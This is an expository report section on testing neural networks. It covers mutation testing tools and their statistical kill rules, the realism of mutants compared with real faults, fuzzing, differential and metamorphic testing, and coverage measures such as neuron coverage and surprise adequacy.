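Mutation testing uses small changes, such as a swapped comparison sign, although real bugs are often larger. The case for this rests on two hypotheses that go back to a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so their mistakes tend to be small. The coupling effect is the claim that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors will also catch most complex ones. For example, if a programmer gets both the sign and the number wrong and writes "<= 31", the test at exactly 30 will catch that too.

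Good empirical evidence supports the coupling effect in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reviews three studies. Just and colleagues found in 2014 that mutation scores in several Java projects correlated significantly with the detection of real faults. Petrović and colleagues found in 2021 that tests written to kill mutants at Google also detected real bugs in production systems. Laurent and colleagues found high rates of coupling in a larger collection of bugs in 2022.

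This does not mean that mutants look like real bugs. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) recall their earlier finding that even chains of hand-designed mutations failed to reproduce most real faults in conventional programs. The findings are compatible, because the same test can catch a mutant and a bug that have little in common in the code.

### Two ways to mutate a network

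A network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, so swapping comparison signs in the code that runs it achieves little. Researchers instead either change the training data or training program and retrain the network, or directly alter the weights, neurons or layers of a trained network.

MuNN and DeepMutation introduced mutation testing of neural networks in 2018. DeepCrime followed in 2021 with mutation operators derived from real faults, collected from Stack Overflow, GitHub and interviews with experts.

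| Tool | When it makes the change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| MuNN | After training | Delete a neuron, change a weight |
| DeepMutation | Before or after | Mislabel training data, remove a layer |
| DeepMutation++ | After training | Add noise to weights, invert a neuron's output, duplicate a layer |
| DeepCrime | Before training | Remove training data, lower the learning rate, change the loss function |
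| MuFF | After training | Shrink a random selection of weights |

A change to a trained weight resembles the hardware faults described earlier, but here the tester wants to know whether the test set reveals it.

The most interesting operator for rare inputs is one of DeepCrime's, which removes training data from classes that already have few examples. It imitates a failure by the developers to collect a rare case. If the mutant passes the tests as easily as the original, the test set probably has too few examples of that class to show whether the network has learned it. The operator works on labelled classes, so it can remove pictures of lorries but can't single out white lorries against a bright sky unless somebody has labelled them separately.

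### When is a network mutant dead?

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so two networks trained on the same data with the same program will give different outputs on some inputs. If a retrained mutant misclassifies an image that the original classified correctly, the mutation may not be the cause.

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical rule in 2020 to deal with this, and DeepCrime uses it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, explain how it works. The tester trains the original 20 times and the mutated version 20 times, and treats each group of 20 networks as one program. Every network takes the whole test set, which gives 20 accuracies for the original and 20 for the mutant. The test set kills the mutant if

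p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.5.

Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect, and d is the effect size,

d = (mean accuracy of originals − mean accuracy of mutants) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how much accuracy varies from one training to the next. With 20 networks on each side, an ordinary t-test needs a d of about 0.64 to reach p < 0.05, so the effect-size condition only starts to matter when the tester trains more copies.

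The rule solves the problem of randomness, but it also makes mutation testing much less useful for rare inputs. In the braking program, one test at exactly 30 was enough to kill the mutant, but a network mutant is killed only if the average over the whole test set changes. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 10 of a rare kind, and the mutation makes every copy of the network fail on all 10. Accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. If accuracy normally varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, d is 0.5, and 20 trainings will usually be too few to establish a difference, so the mutant will survive even though the test set contains the images that expose it.

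The verdict can also depend on which copies the tester happened to train. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 copies of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and 200 copies of each of five mutants made by removing part of the training data. They repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 other networks from these pools and applied DeepCrime's rule.

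| Training data removed | Share of draws in which the rule declared a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The rule declares unmutated networks to be mutants 6% of the time. This troubles Tambon and colleagues, but it is close to the one false alarm in twenty that a 5% significance threshold allows by design. The middle rows are a bigger problem, because two testers with the same data, network and test set could easily reach opposite verdicts on a mutant trained with 9% of the data removed.

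They suggest reporting a probability instead of a verdict. If k out of N draws kill the mutant, and the tester starts with no opinion about the true probability of a kill, then that probability follows the distribution

Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k),

whose mean is (k + 1)/(N + 2). They then repeat the calculation on resampled sets of networks and average the results, to allow for the limited number they have trained. This gives a more honest answer for mild mutants, but it does not make them easier to detect, and it requires far more than 20 trainings.

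### DeepCrime's mutation score

Many of DeepCrime's operators have an adjustable strength, such as the share of training data to remove. The tool searches for the weakest setting at which a test set still kills the mutant. It tries the strongest setting, then the midpoint of the range, and keeps halving the range until it has located this weakest setting closely enough.

DeepCrime does this for both the test set and the training set, and compares the results. The training set serves as the reference because a network should be most sensitive to the data that formed it. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, give an example in which the training set kills every mutant with at least 10% of the data removed, and the test set kills those with at least 25% removed. The largest possible removal is 99%, so the score is

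(0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.83.

If even the training set cannot kill a mutant, DeepCrime treats it as "likely equivalent" and leaves it out of the score. This is a practical way to handle equivalent mutants, but it works poorly for rare inputs. A mutant may behave just like the original on all the training data but differently on a kind of scene that the data lacks. DeepCrime will then discard the mutant, although such scenes are exactly what a tester of rare conditions cares about.

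DeepMutation++ has a simpler definition. It counts a mutant as killed for a class if the original network classifies at least one test image of that class correctly and the mutant misclassifies it. In principle, this definition is better for rare inputs. But it is applied to only one copy of each mutant, so it would also count a difference caused by chance.

### The cost of retraining

Training each mutant twenty times takes a long time. Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues on LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits. The analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which is more than 150 times as long. A large driving model would take far longer than LeNet-5 to train even once.

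Altering trained networks takes little computation, but the results can vary widely. Kim and colleagues made two mutants of the same digit network using a DeepMutation++ operator that inverts the output of neurons, and the mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. Some operators damage a network so badly that almost any test set kills the mutant, which makes it useless for judging the quality of the tests.

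Their own tool, MuFF, makes gentler changes. Its weight inhibitor picks 5% of the weights at random and multiplies each by a factor below one:

w′ = w × (1 − λ).

A second operator does the same to the outgoing weights of selected neurons. Neither operator changes a weight's sign. MuFF uses the same halving search as DeepCrime to find a small λ at which the training set can still kill the mutants. At each step it starts from 20 trained originals and generates more mutated copies until the standard error of their average accuracy is below 5% of that average. It rejects a setting if 100 copies are not enough.

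To compare the tools, Kim and colleagues measured how much the mutation score drops when a strong test set is replaced by a weak one:

sensitivity = (score of strong set − score of weak set) / score of strong set.

For image and speech classifiers, the weak set left out inputs on which the network had low confidence. Sensitivity therefore shows whether the score falls when difficult cases are missing, as a tester of rare inputs needs it to. Average sensitivity over four networks was about 77% for MuFF, 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. MuFF's advantage over DeepCrime was uneven. On a network that estimates gaze direction, MuFF reached only 29%, compared with 26% for DeepCrime.

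MuFF took an average of 339 seconds per mutant, compared with 20,545 for DeepCrime and 23 for DeepMutation++. It was 61 times faster than DeepCrime overall, though the factor ranged from 6 on the digit network to 132 on the gaze network. One of the four networks steered a simulated car, which makes it a decision system as this report uses the term. MuFF needed 21 to 29 copies to get a stable mutant of this network, while six of DeepMutation++'s operators needed more than 80 on average.

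A mutant can be sensitive without being realistic. Kim and colleagues found that neurons in MuFF's mutants behave quite differently from those in DeepCrime's, and developers don't shrink 5% of the weights by mistake. MuFF's scores can help compare test sets, but they are not direct evidence that a higher-scoring test set will catch more real faults.

### Do the mutants behave like real faults?

Nobody had tested this for neural networks until 2025. Real faults are hard to study because few can be reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues began with 221 faults from four public datasets and could use 86, each with a faulty and a corrected version.

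They generated mutants from each corrected version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, training every version five times. An input t "kills" a network if the corrected version classifies it correctly and that network does not. The killing probability KP(t) is the share of the five copies that t kills. They then compared the killing probabilities of a mutant M and the real fault F in two ways. Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that kill the mutant also reveal the fault:

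CS = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ KP_M(t),

where the sums run over all test inputs. Behavioural similarity also penalises inputs that reveal the fault but do not kill the mutant:

IoU = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)).

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose three inputs kill a mutant with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and reveal the real fault with probabilities 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8. The coupling strength is 0.6/0.6 = 1, because every input that kills the mutant reveals the fault at least as often. The similarity is only 0.6/2.2 = 0.27, because the fault is much more severe than the mutant.

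Mutants made before training came out ahead on both measures. The table shows for how many faults DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median.

| Dataset | Origin of the faults | Faults | Highest coupling | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | Training data | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | Training program | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | Training program | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | Training program | 24 | 18 | 17 |
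| Total | | 86 | 56 | 64 |

Ahmed and colleagues credited ties to DeepCrime, so these counts slightly favour it. Their statistical tests do not depend on the counts, but compare the medians fault by fault. They reported the result as a rank correlation, which is 0 if neither tool has an advantage and 1 if DeepCrime is ahead on every fault. Against DeepMutation++ with its default settings, the correlation was 0.758 for coupling and 0.845 for similarity. When they also used more aggressive settings for DeepMutation++, the correlations fell to 0.467 and 0.623. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

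The absolute values are less encouraging. Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling strength between 0.5 and 0.6 and a median similarity between about 0.15 and 0.25. For mutants made after training, the best operator had a coupling strength of about 0.50, and none reached a similarity of 0.20. Even a realistic mutant therefore shares only a modest part of its behaviour with the fault it is meant to represent. For faults in the training data, no mutant of either kind came close to a perfect match.

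In seven cases both measures were close to zero, mostly because nearly all the mutants had perfect accuracy on a very easy test set. DeepMutation++ was also at some disadvantage on similarity because by default it discards any mutant whose accuracy falls too far, and the mild mutants that remain cannot closely match a severe fault.

For rare inputs, the kind of fault matters more than any of these numbers. The most common faults in the collection were unsuitable training settings and wrong activation functions, the fixed functions that neurons apply to their sums. These faults tend to make a network worse in general. Inputs with low killing probabilities also contribute little to both formulas. The study is good evidence that mutants made before training are the better substitutes for ordinary development mistakes, but it provides much less evidence about a network that performs well overall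 and fails on an unusual scene.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

If retraining produces better mutants but costs too much, it might be possible to predict what retraining would have done to the weights. TensorMutation attempts this. It takes a trained network with weights θ and a description of a mutation, such as "halve the learning rate", and predicts the change Δ that the mutation would have caused. The mutant's weights are then

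θ′ = θ + Δ.

The predictor is a neural network that represents each input network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines connecting them, so it can handle networks of different sizes. Ahmed and colleagues assembled 25,252 pairs of original networks and DeepCrime mutants by applying 11 operators to 71 small classifiers. They trained the predictor on 55 of the classifiers and held back nine for testing. They trained it to match both the direction of the weight change and the mutant's behaviour on a sample of inputs.

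As a control, Ahmed and colleagues matched every predicted change with changes of the same size in random directions. If the random mutants were just as realistic, the predictor would have learned how much to alter a network but nothing useful about the direction.

On 12 real faults, the median similarities were as follows.

| Method | Median similarity to the real fault | p-value against TensorMutation |
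|---|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 | |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 | 0.322 |
| Random change of equal size | 0.117 | 0.168 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 | 0.018 |

The p-values are corrected for three comparisons. TensorMutation was significantly better than DeepMutation++, but not significantly better than the random changes. It did beat the random changes on nine of the ten faults where the scores differed, and an experiment with only 12 faults could easily have missed a real advantage. Ahmed and colleagues also caution that a non-significant result does not show that the methods are equivalent.

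The random control also scored almost as well as DeepCrime, whose mutants require full retraining. This suggests that similarity depends heavily on how severe a mutant is. In five of the subjects, all from defect4ML, DeepCrime's mutants were often much too mild. In four of these, the real faults caused roughly 4 to 120 times as many wrong answers as the mutants did, which severely limited how similar the two could be. DeepCrime is designed to find mutants that are hard to kill. Such mutants help expose weak tests but are poor imitations of conspicuous faults, so a tester may need different mutants for the two purposes.

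The predictions were rough. On the nine held-out networks, the prediction error was typically 1.03 times the size of the true change, slightly worse than the ratio of exactly 1 that predicting no change would have given. The predicted direction was better than chance, with a median cosine similarity of 0.227, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. All the networks tested were simple fully connected ones, so it is not yet known whether the approach works on systems similar to modern vision systems.

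### Generating inputs that kill mutants

When a mutant of ordinary code survives, the tester can read the changed line and work out which test is missing. Testers cannot do the same with a neural network mutant. For example, if a network trained with a lower learning rate survives, the tester cannot tell from that change which image to add to the test set.

DeepMetis searches for the missing inputs automatically. It starts with training inputs that the original network handles correctly and changes them in small steps. For handwritten digits, it converts the image into smooth curves, moves one of the points that define them, and turns the result back into pixels. For the gaze network, it varies the settings of a program that renders eyes, so the true direction of gaze is known.

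Each new input x gets a score from several copies of the mutant:

f(x) = Σ (confidence in the right answer − highest confidence in any wrong answer),

with −1 for every copy that already gives a wrong answer. The search favours inputs with low scores, and also inputs unlike those it has already found. It saves an input if at least one copy of the original gets it right and at least one copy of the mutant gets it wrong. Riccio and colleagues obtained the best balance of results and running time with one original and five mutant copies.

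The standard test sets already had mutation scores of 100% for digits and 92.5% for gaze, too high for the experiment, so Riccio and colleagues made weaker ones. For digits, they removed every image on which the network was less than fully confident, because such images are typically the difficult corner cases that expose mutants. They then chose mutants that the weak sets had failed to kill. DeepMetis raised the average score on these from 2% to 89% for digits, with an average of 19 new images per mutant, and from 29% to 68% for gaze, with 517. DLFuzz, an existing tool that alters pixels directly, did nearly as well on digits (85%) but needed 91 images, and someone has to check the label of each one.

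Riccio and colleagues also ran a harder test, which checked whether the new inputs would kill mutants that DeepMetis had not used to generate them. They left out one mutant at a time, together with all others from the same operator, and generated inputs from the rest. The enlarged test sets killed the omitted mutant in 82% of runs (90% for digits and 71% for gaze), though a few mutants survived nearly every time. This supports a limited form of the coupling effect for networks, since inputs that expose some faults often expose different ones. But the omitted faults were also DeepCrime mutants, so the result does not show that the inputs would catch real faults.

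The new inputs are similar to familiar ones. A digit with a slightly shifted curve may fall near the boundary between a 4 and a 9, much as 30 metres lies on the boundary between braking and not braking. DeepMetis therefore finds difficult examples of known kinds of input, but it will not generate a kind of scene that is absent from both the training data and the rendering program.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

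The networks in these experiments all learned from examples with known answers, and the method needs some changes to work on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A tester can alter the weights of a trained policy just as in any other network. Reinforcement learning also adds things to mutate before training, such as the reward. A tester could halve the penalty for a collision, retrain the policy 20 times, and see whether the test scenarios reveal the difference. But an action that differs from the original policy's is not necessarily wrong, because braking early and changing lanes may both avoid an accident, so the tester would have to compare total rewards or numbers of collisions instead of individual actions. A policy's actions also determine what it observes next, so each test has to be a whole scenario with a starting situation, and two policies may soon receive different inputs.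 If no scenario leads to the rare situation in which the weaker penalty matters, the mutant will survive. Rewards that vary a lot between trainings would make the statistical rule even less sensitive to rare failures than it is for classifiers.

### Does a high score say anything about the network?

Panichella and Liem doubt that much of this work is mutation testing. They compare training to a style of programming in which the tests come first and the programmer revises the code until it passes them. The training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program, and the training examples are the tests. On this view, an operator that mislabels training data changes the tests rather than the program. Only changes to a trained network clearly fit the classical definition, and some of those are unrealistic. For example, no training algorithm would duplicate a layer.

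The later results of Ahmed and colleagues make this choice uncomfortable, because the operators that fit the definition least well produce the mutants that behave most like real faults. Whether a technique counts as mutation testing matters little to a tester, though. If developers remove a rare class from the training data and no test reveals the removal, they have learned something useful about their tests.

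The objection to the underlying hypotheses is more serious. The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that the program is already close to correct. Panichella and Liem argue that nobody can tell how close a network is to the behaviour its developers want, because even perfect performance on the test data would not guarantee that behaviour. They also see no clear distinction between simple and complex mutants in networks, since retraining without any mutation can change every weight and mutating one neuron may have no effect. Without that distinction, the coupling effect is hard to state, let alone rely on.

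A mutation score therefore measures the quality of the test set, not of the network. The standard digit test set scored 100% in experiments by Riccio and colleagues, but its images come from the same collection as the training images, so the score does not show how the network would classify a digit in an unfamiliar style.

Even for ordinary code, mutation scores measure the quality of the tests rather than the program. Riccio and colleagues argue that a test set which cannot kill a DeepCrime mutant is also unlikely to expose a similar real fault. The results from the weakened test sets partly support this, since the scores fell sharply once the difficult images were gone. A low score is therefore a good reason to look for missing tests, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, because the mutants represent only some of the possible faults and the statistical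 rule can overlook rare differences.

Mutation testing also has the same limitation as the golden run in fault injection, because an input can kill a mutant only if the original network handles it correctly. With ordinary code, a tester who adds the test at 30 metres has to work out the right answer and may discover a bug in the original. DeepMetis, however, replaces any input that the original networks get wrong during its search. A tester looking for rare failures should keep those inputs, since each one with a correct label is a failure of the original network.

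Mutants can sometimes help find what is wrong with such a network. In *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023) mutate each layer of a faulty network and record which test results change. If changes to a layer tend to correct wrong answers without spoiling right ones, the fault is probably in that layer. Their tool, deepmufl, ranked the faulty layer first for 53 of 109 bugs from Stack Overflow, compared with 30 that the best competing tool detected. With a random half of the mutants, it still found 49. The tool needs test inputs that the network already gets wrong. It covers only mistakes in the network's design, such as a wrong activation function or a missing layer, so it would not identify a rare case that the training data left out.

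## Generating unusual inputs and judging the response

DeepMetis and deepmufl both start from inputs whose right answers are known. A tester checking how a system handles rare conditions often has neither the inputs nor the answers. For hand-written code, engineers have long been able to generate unusual inputs with little effort and detect failures by watching for crashes. Testers can use much the same inputs on neural networks, but they need another way to judge the results.

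### Boundaries and combinations

Mistakes in hand-written code tend to occur at the values where its behaviour is supposed to change. A tester of the program that brakes below 30 metres will therefore try 29, 30 and 31, and also zero, a negative number and the largest distance the sensor can report. The specification shows where these boundaries are, but a tester of a network usually has to find them by experiment.

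Some failures appear only when several inputs take particular values together. Ballista could try all 3,120 combinations of its test values for `read`, but that total grows quickly as inputs are added. The collision-avoidance network has seven inputs, so five test values for each would give 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each input appear at least once with every value of every other input. Seven inputs form 21 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for 525 in total. One test covers 21 of these, so the tester needs at least 25 tests, and about 30 are enough in practice.

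Pairwise testing can rely on so few tests only if failures require no more than two conditions. Thirty tests can cover at most 1,050 of the 4,375 possible combinations of three values, or 24%. The Tesla crash described earlier involved a white trailer, a bright sky and an unusually high ride height. A pairwise test set would have combined all three only by chance.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) started the practice after one of them was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and the rain added stray characters to his typing that crashed ordinary programs. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, they wrote a program called `fuzz` that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard programs, including editors, compilers and mail software.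 The streams ran up to 100,000 characters, with and without control characters. On the six systems they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung.

Thirty years later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the experiment with updated tools in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021). They found that 9 of 74 programs failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). The lists of programs differ, so these rates are only roughly comparable with the old ones. Some of the bugs had been in the code for years, and the researchers point out that regular fuzzing would have caught them much sooner.

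Purely random input can fail to get past the code that first receives it, which matters a great deal for learned systems. In 1995 the Wisconsin group sent random data to programs that use the X Window graphics system, and most of it got no further than the code that handles incoming messages. When the group made the messages more valid, with mouse events inside real windows and a key release for every key press, the tests reached deeper into the programs and found more bugs.

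### Why a network gives no such warning

Miller and colleagues sorted the 1989 runs into crashes, hangs and successes, counting a run as a success if the program ended normally, whatever it had printed. As with Ballista, crashes served as a test oracle that took no extra work to build, and they exposed many bugs because memory errors often crash a program.

A network given random dots will almost never crash. An image classifier typically turns its final scores z into confidences with the softmax function,

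pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and these always add up to 1. If the dots happen to produce scores of 9 for "lorry", 2 for "car" and 1 for "pedestrian", the output is "lorry" with 99.9% confidence. Unless the designers have added one, there is no answer for "none of these". The tester therefore needs a substitute for the missing specification.

### Comparing several models

If several networks do the same job and one disagrees with the rest, at least one is probably wrong. Checking for such disagreements is called differential testing, and engineers had long used it on compilers and other ordinary software. Pei and colleagues applied it to networks with their tool DeepXplore, which also searches for inputs that cause disagreements.

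DeepXplore starts with an input x that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes x to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c, so the first two terms together grow when network j's confidence falls while the others' stays high. The last term is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The program calculates how this quantity changes with each pixel, changes the pixel values by a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats until the networks' predictions differ. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead of the input.

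Without limits, such a search would produce meaningless patterns, so Pei and colleagues restricted the changes it could make. For images, the program could brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android malware, it could only add entries to the file that declares an app's components and permissions, so the malicious code still worked.

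They tested three networks for each of five tasks, using 2,000 starting inputs for each network.

| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| Photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000 |

The program found a disagreement in about a second on a laptop. The disagreement counts show how easily a search can find inputs on which the networks differ, but they are not failure rates, because the program was searching for such inputs. A disagreement also doesn't show which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues sometimes took the majority's label as correct and used the newly labelled images to retrain digit-recognition networks. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images.

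Comparing networks cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, because most networks are built and trained independently. Their own three steering networks were not very independent, since all were variants of one NVIDIA design and learned from the same driving recordings. If three networks each misjudged 5% of scenes independently, they would all fail together in one scene out of 8,000. But the method is weakest on rare kinds of scene that are missing from the networks' shared training data. If each network had a 90% chance of misjudging such scenes, all three would fail in 73% of them, even if those chances were independent, and the tester would see nothing whenever they made the same mistake.

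The networks must also differ enough to disagree. When Pei and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on data that differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average to find one when 100 images differed, and 257 when 10,000 differed.

### Comparing related inputs

A tester with only one network can compare its answers to two related inputs. A metamorphic relation states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, light rain should hardly affect the steering angle on a given stretch of road. If f is the network and T adds rain to an image x, the relation is

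|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. Nobody has to know the correct angle. DeepTest, a tool from 2018 for driving networks, uses relations of this kind. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it combines image transformations in a greedy search, keeping those that activate more neurons.

The table shows four invented results with ε set to 2 degrees. Positive angles mean steering right. The safe angles are included only for the reader, because a tester who knew them would not need the relation.

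| Scene | Safe angles | Dry image | Rainy image | Difference | Result of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow straight road | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Fail |
| Wide, empty lane | −3 to 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Fail |
| Left bend | −14 to −10 | −3.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Road with a long shadow | −1 to 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Fail |

On the narrow road, the test correctly exposes an error caused by the rain. On the wide lane, it raises a false alarm, because both angles are safe. On the left bend, the car would leave the road in either weather, but the test passes because the two wrong answers agree. In the shadow scene, the test detects a real error, but the error is in the dry image, so a tester who assumed the original answer was right would look for the fault in the wrong place.

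Raising ε to 4 degrees would remove the false alarm, but it would also hide any real error of 3 degrees. The error on the left bend would remain hidden at either setting, though a different relation might expose it. If the tester mirrors the image, the angle should change sign, so a network that outputs −3 for the left bend should output 3 for its mirror image. If it outputs 11 instead, at least one of the outputs is wrong. This relation also produces false alarms, because the mirrored traffic drives on the wrong side of the road.

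### Rules about the outcome

For a policy that controls a vehicle, the tester can judge outcomes instead of individual actions. A rule might say that the car must not hit anything, or that it must stay in its lane. Such rules avoid the false alarm in the wide lane because they allow any action that ends safely. They require a simulator or a test track, and usually a search over whole sequences of events.

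An outcome rule can still lead testers to misjudge the system. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision, so the failure may not reflect the quality of the policy. Conversely, a car that misses a pedestrian by 10 centimetres has obeyed a rule against collisions. Testers can require a minimum distance and count only collisions that a competent driver could have avoided, but then they have to define a competent driver.

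### Neuron coverage

A generator can produce images indefinitely, so it needs some way to choose which ones to try. Neuron coverage, the measure that DeepXplore introduced, steers it towards parts of the network that no test has yet activated. For a set of tests T and a network with neurons N, it is

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x and t is a threshold. If a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, the coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%.

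The result depends heavily on t. Pei and colleagues rescaled outputs from 0 to 1 within each layer and set t = 0.75. Ten random images then covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in their driving networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons. It also notes that some corner cases were still undiscovered when coverage reached 100%, so full coverage is not a reason to stop testing.

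Later measures divide each neuron's behaviour more finely. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and describes dozens of these measures. One divides the range of outputs that a neuron produced during training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond that range. For instance, if a neuron's output stayed between 0 and 8 in training, a test that drives it to 11 puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. The second measure is closer to what a tester of rare inputs wants, although such a state may not affect the final decision.

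### Surprise and maps of features

Surprise adequacy, introduced in 2019, measures how unfamiliar a whole input is to the network. The tester records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for every training example and treats each record as a point in space. The distance-based version for classifiers is

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖.

Here α(x) is the record for the new input x, a is the nearest training example of the class that the network assigns to x, and b is the nearest example to a from any other class. If x lies 6 units from a, and a lies 4 units from b, the surprise is 6/4 = 1.5. The new input is farther from its assigned class than that class is from its neighbour, which is a good reason to examine it. A similar distance can also be used to trigger an alarm while the system is in operation.

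Surprise has no natural upper limit, so to calculate a coverage score, testers choose a range, divide it into equal buckets and count the buckets that contain at least one test. A test set that fills 40 of 100 buckets scores 40%. An input with high surprise is not necessarily realistic, since the most surprising input may be random dots.

Maps of input features classify tests by properties of the input rather than by neuron activity. The tester chooses two properties, such as the sharpness of a bend and the brightness of the scene, divides each into ten steps, and sorts the tests into a grid of 100 cells. An empty cell for sharp bends at night shows much more clearly what to test next than a list of inactive neurons does. However, the grid covers only the properties the tester thought of, and some cells may be impossible to fill.

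A computer can also learn the properties. Dola and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them, and applied combination testing to those numbers. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* cites a strong correlation between their measure and fault detection. But a learned map can be coarse. In that paper's own experiment, a method that groups similar images sorted a standard set of 10,000 test images into 40 clusters, so one image from each cluster was enough to represent the whole set on that measure.

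### The loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer

Modern fuzzers combine random changes with a coverage measure. For a network that steers a car, the loop might run as follows.

1. Choose an image from a collection of starting images.
2. Alter it slightly, for example by blurring or rotating it.
3. Discard the result if it breaks a rule about what counts as a realistic image.
4. Run the network and record the outputs of its neurons.
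5. Check the steering angle against a metamorphic relation or another model, and save the image if the check fails.
6. If the image increased coverage, add it to the collection so that later rounds can alter it further.
7. Repeat until time runs out or coverage reaches a target.

The sixth step makes the search cumulative, which works in written code because a partly correct input can run a new branch. Suppose a program compares its input with 0xdeadbeef one byte at a time, with a separate branch for each byte. A blind fuzzer still has one chance in 4.3 billion of passing all four checks. When the first byte is right, a new branch runs, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that input and moves on to the next byte. Trying every value of each byte in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs.

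For a network, the sixth step relies on an analogy with ordinary software. An input to a program must pass a branch to reach the faulty code behind it, but activating a new neuron need not bring an input any closer to causing a wrong decision. Instead of counting individual neurons, TensorFuzz, a fuzzer from 2019, keeps an image if a layer's outputs are farther than a set distance from all earlier ones. This is a better test of novelty, but it is still useful only if searching for novel inputs leads to failures.

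### Does higher coverage reveal more failures?

Experiments soon cast doubt on the assumption. Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the misclassification rate on natural inputs. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, Li's group explained the earlier successes by noting that the generators were already producing adversarial images, which cause errors whatever the coverage. This could happen with DeepXplore because two of the three terms in its formula push the networks towards disagreement. The disagreements it finds are therefore no evidence that the coverage term helps.

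Pei and colleagues ran the tool with and without that term. In three trials on digits, including it raised neuron coverage by only one or two percentage points and made the generated images more varied. However, the number of disagreements fell each time, for example from 871 to 776. They argue that varied failures are more useful than many copies of one failure. That is a reasonable defence, but they measured variety by how far the pixels had moved from the starting image, which does not show that the failures had different causes.

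Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in 2020 whether neuron coverage was a meaningful target at all. They found that raising it could make inputs less natural, and in some cases went together with finding fewer faults. It could also bias the outputs towards a few classes. They measured this bias as

impartiality = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C,

where p_c is the share of tests that the network assigns to class c and C is the number of classes. With ten classes, an even spread scores 1, while a test set whose outputs all fall into two classes, half in each, scores 0.30. A generator could therefore increase coverage while exploring a smaller part of what the network does.

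Other studies reached similar conclusions about using generated inputs to improve a network. According to the review by Guo and colleagues, Yan and colleagues found in 2020 that retraining on inputs that raise coverage did not necessarily make a network more robust. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with more datasets and networks. In their tests, methods that searched directly for errors found more errors than coverage-guided methods did, and retraining on inputs from one generator did not correct the errors found by the other.

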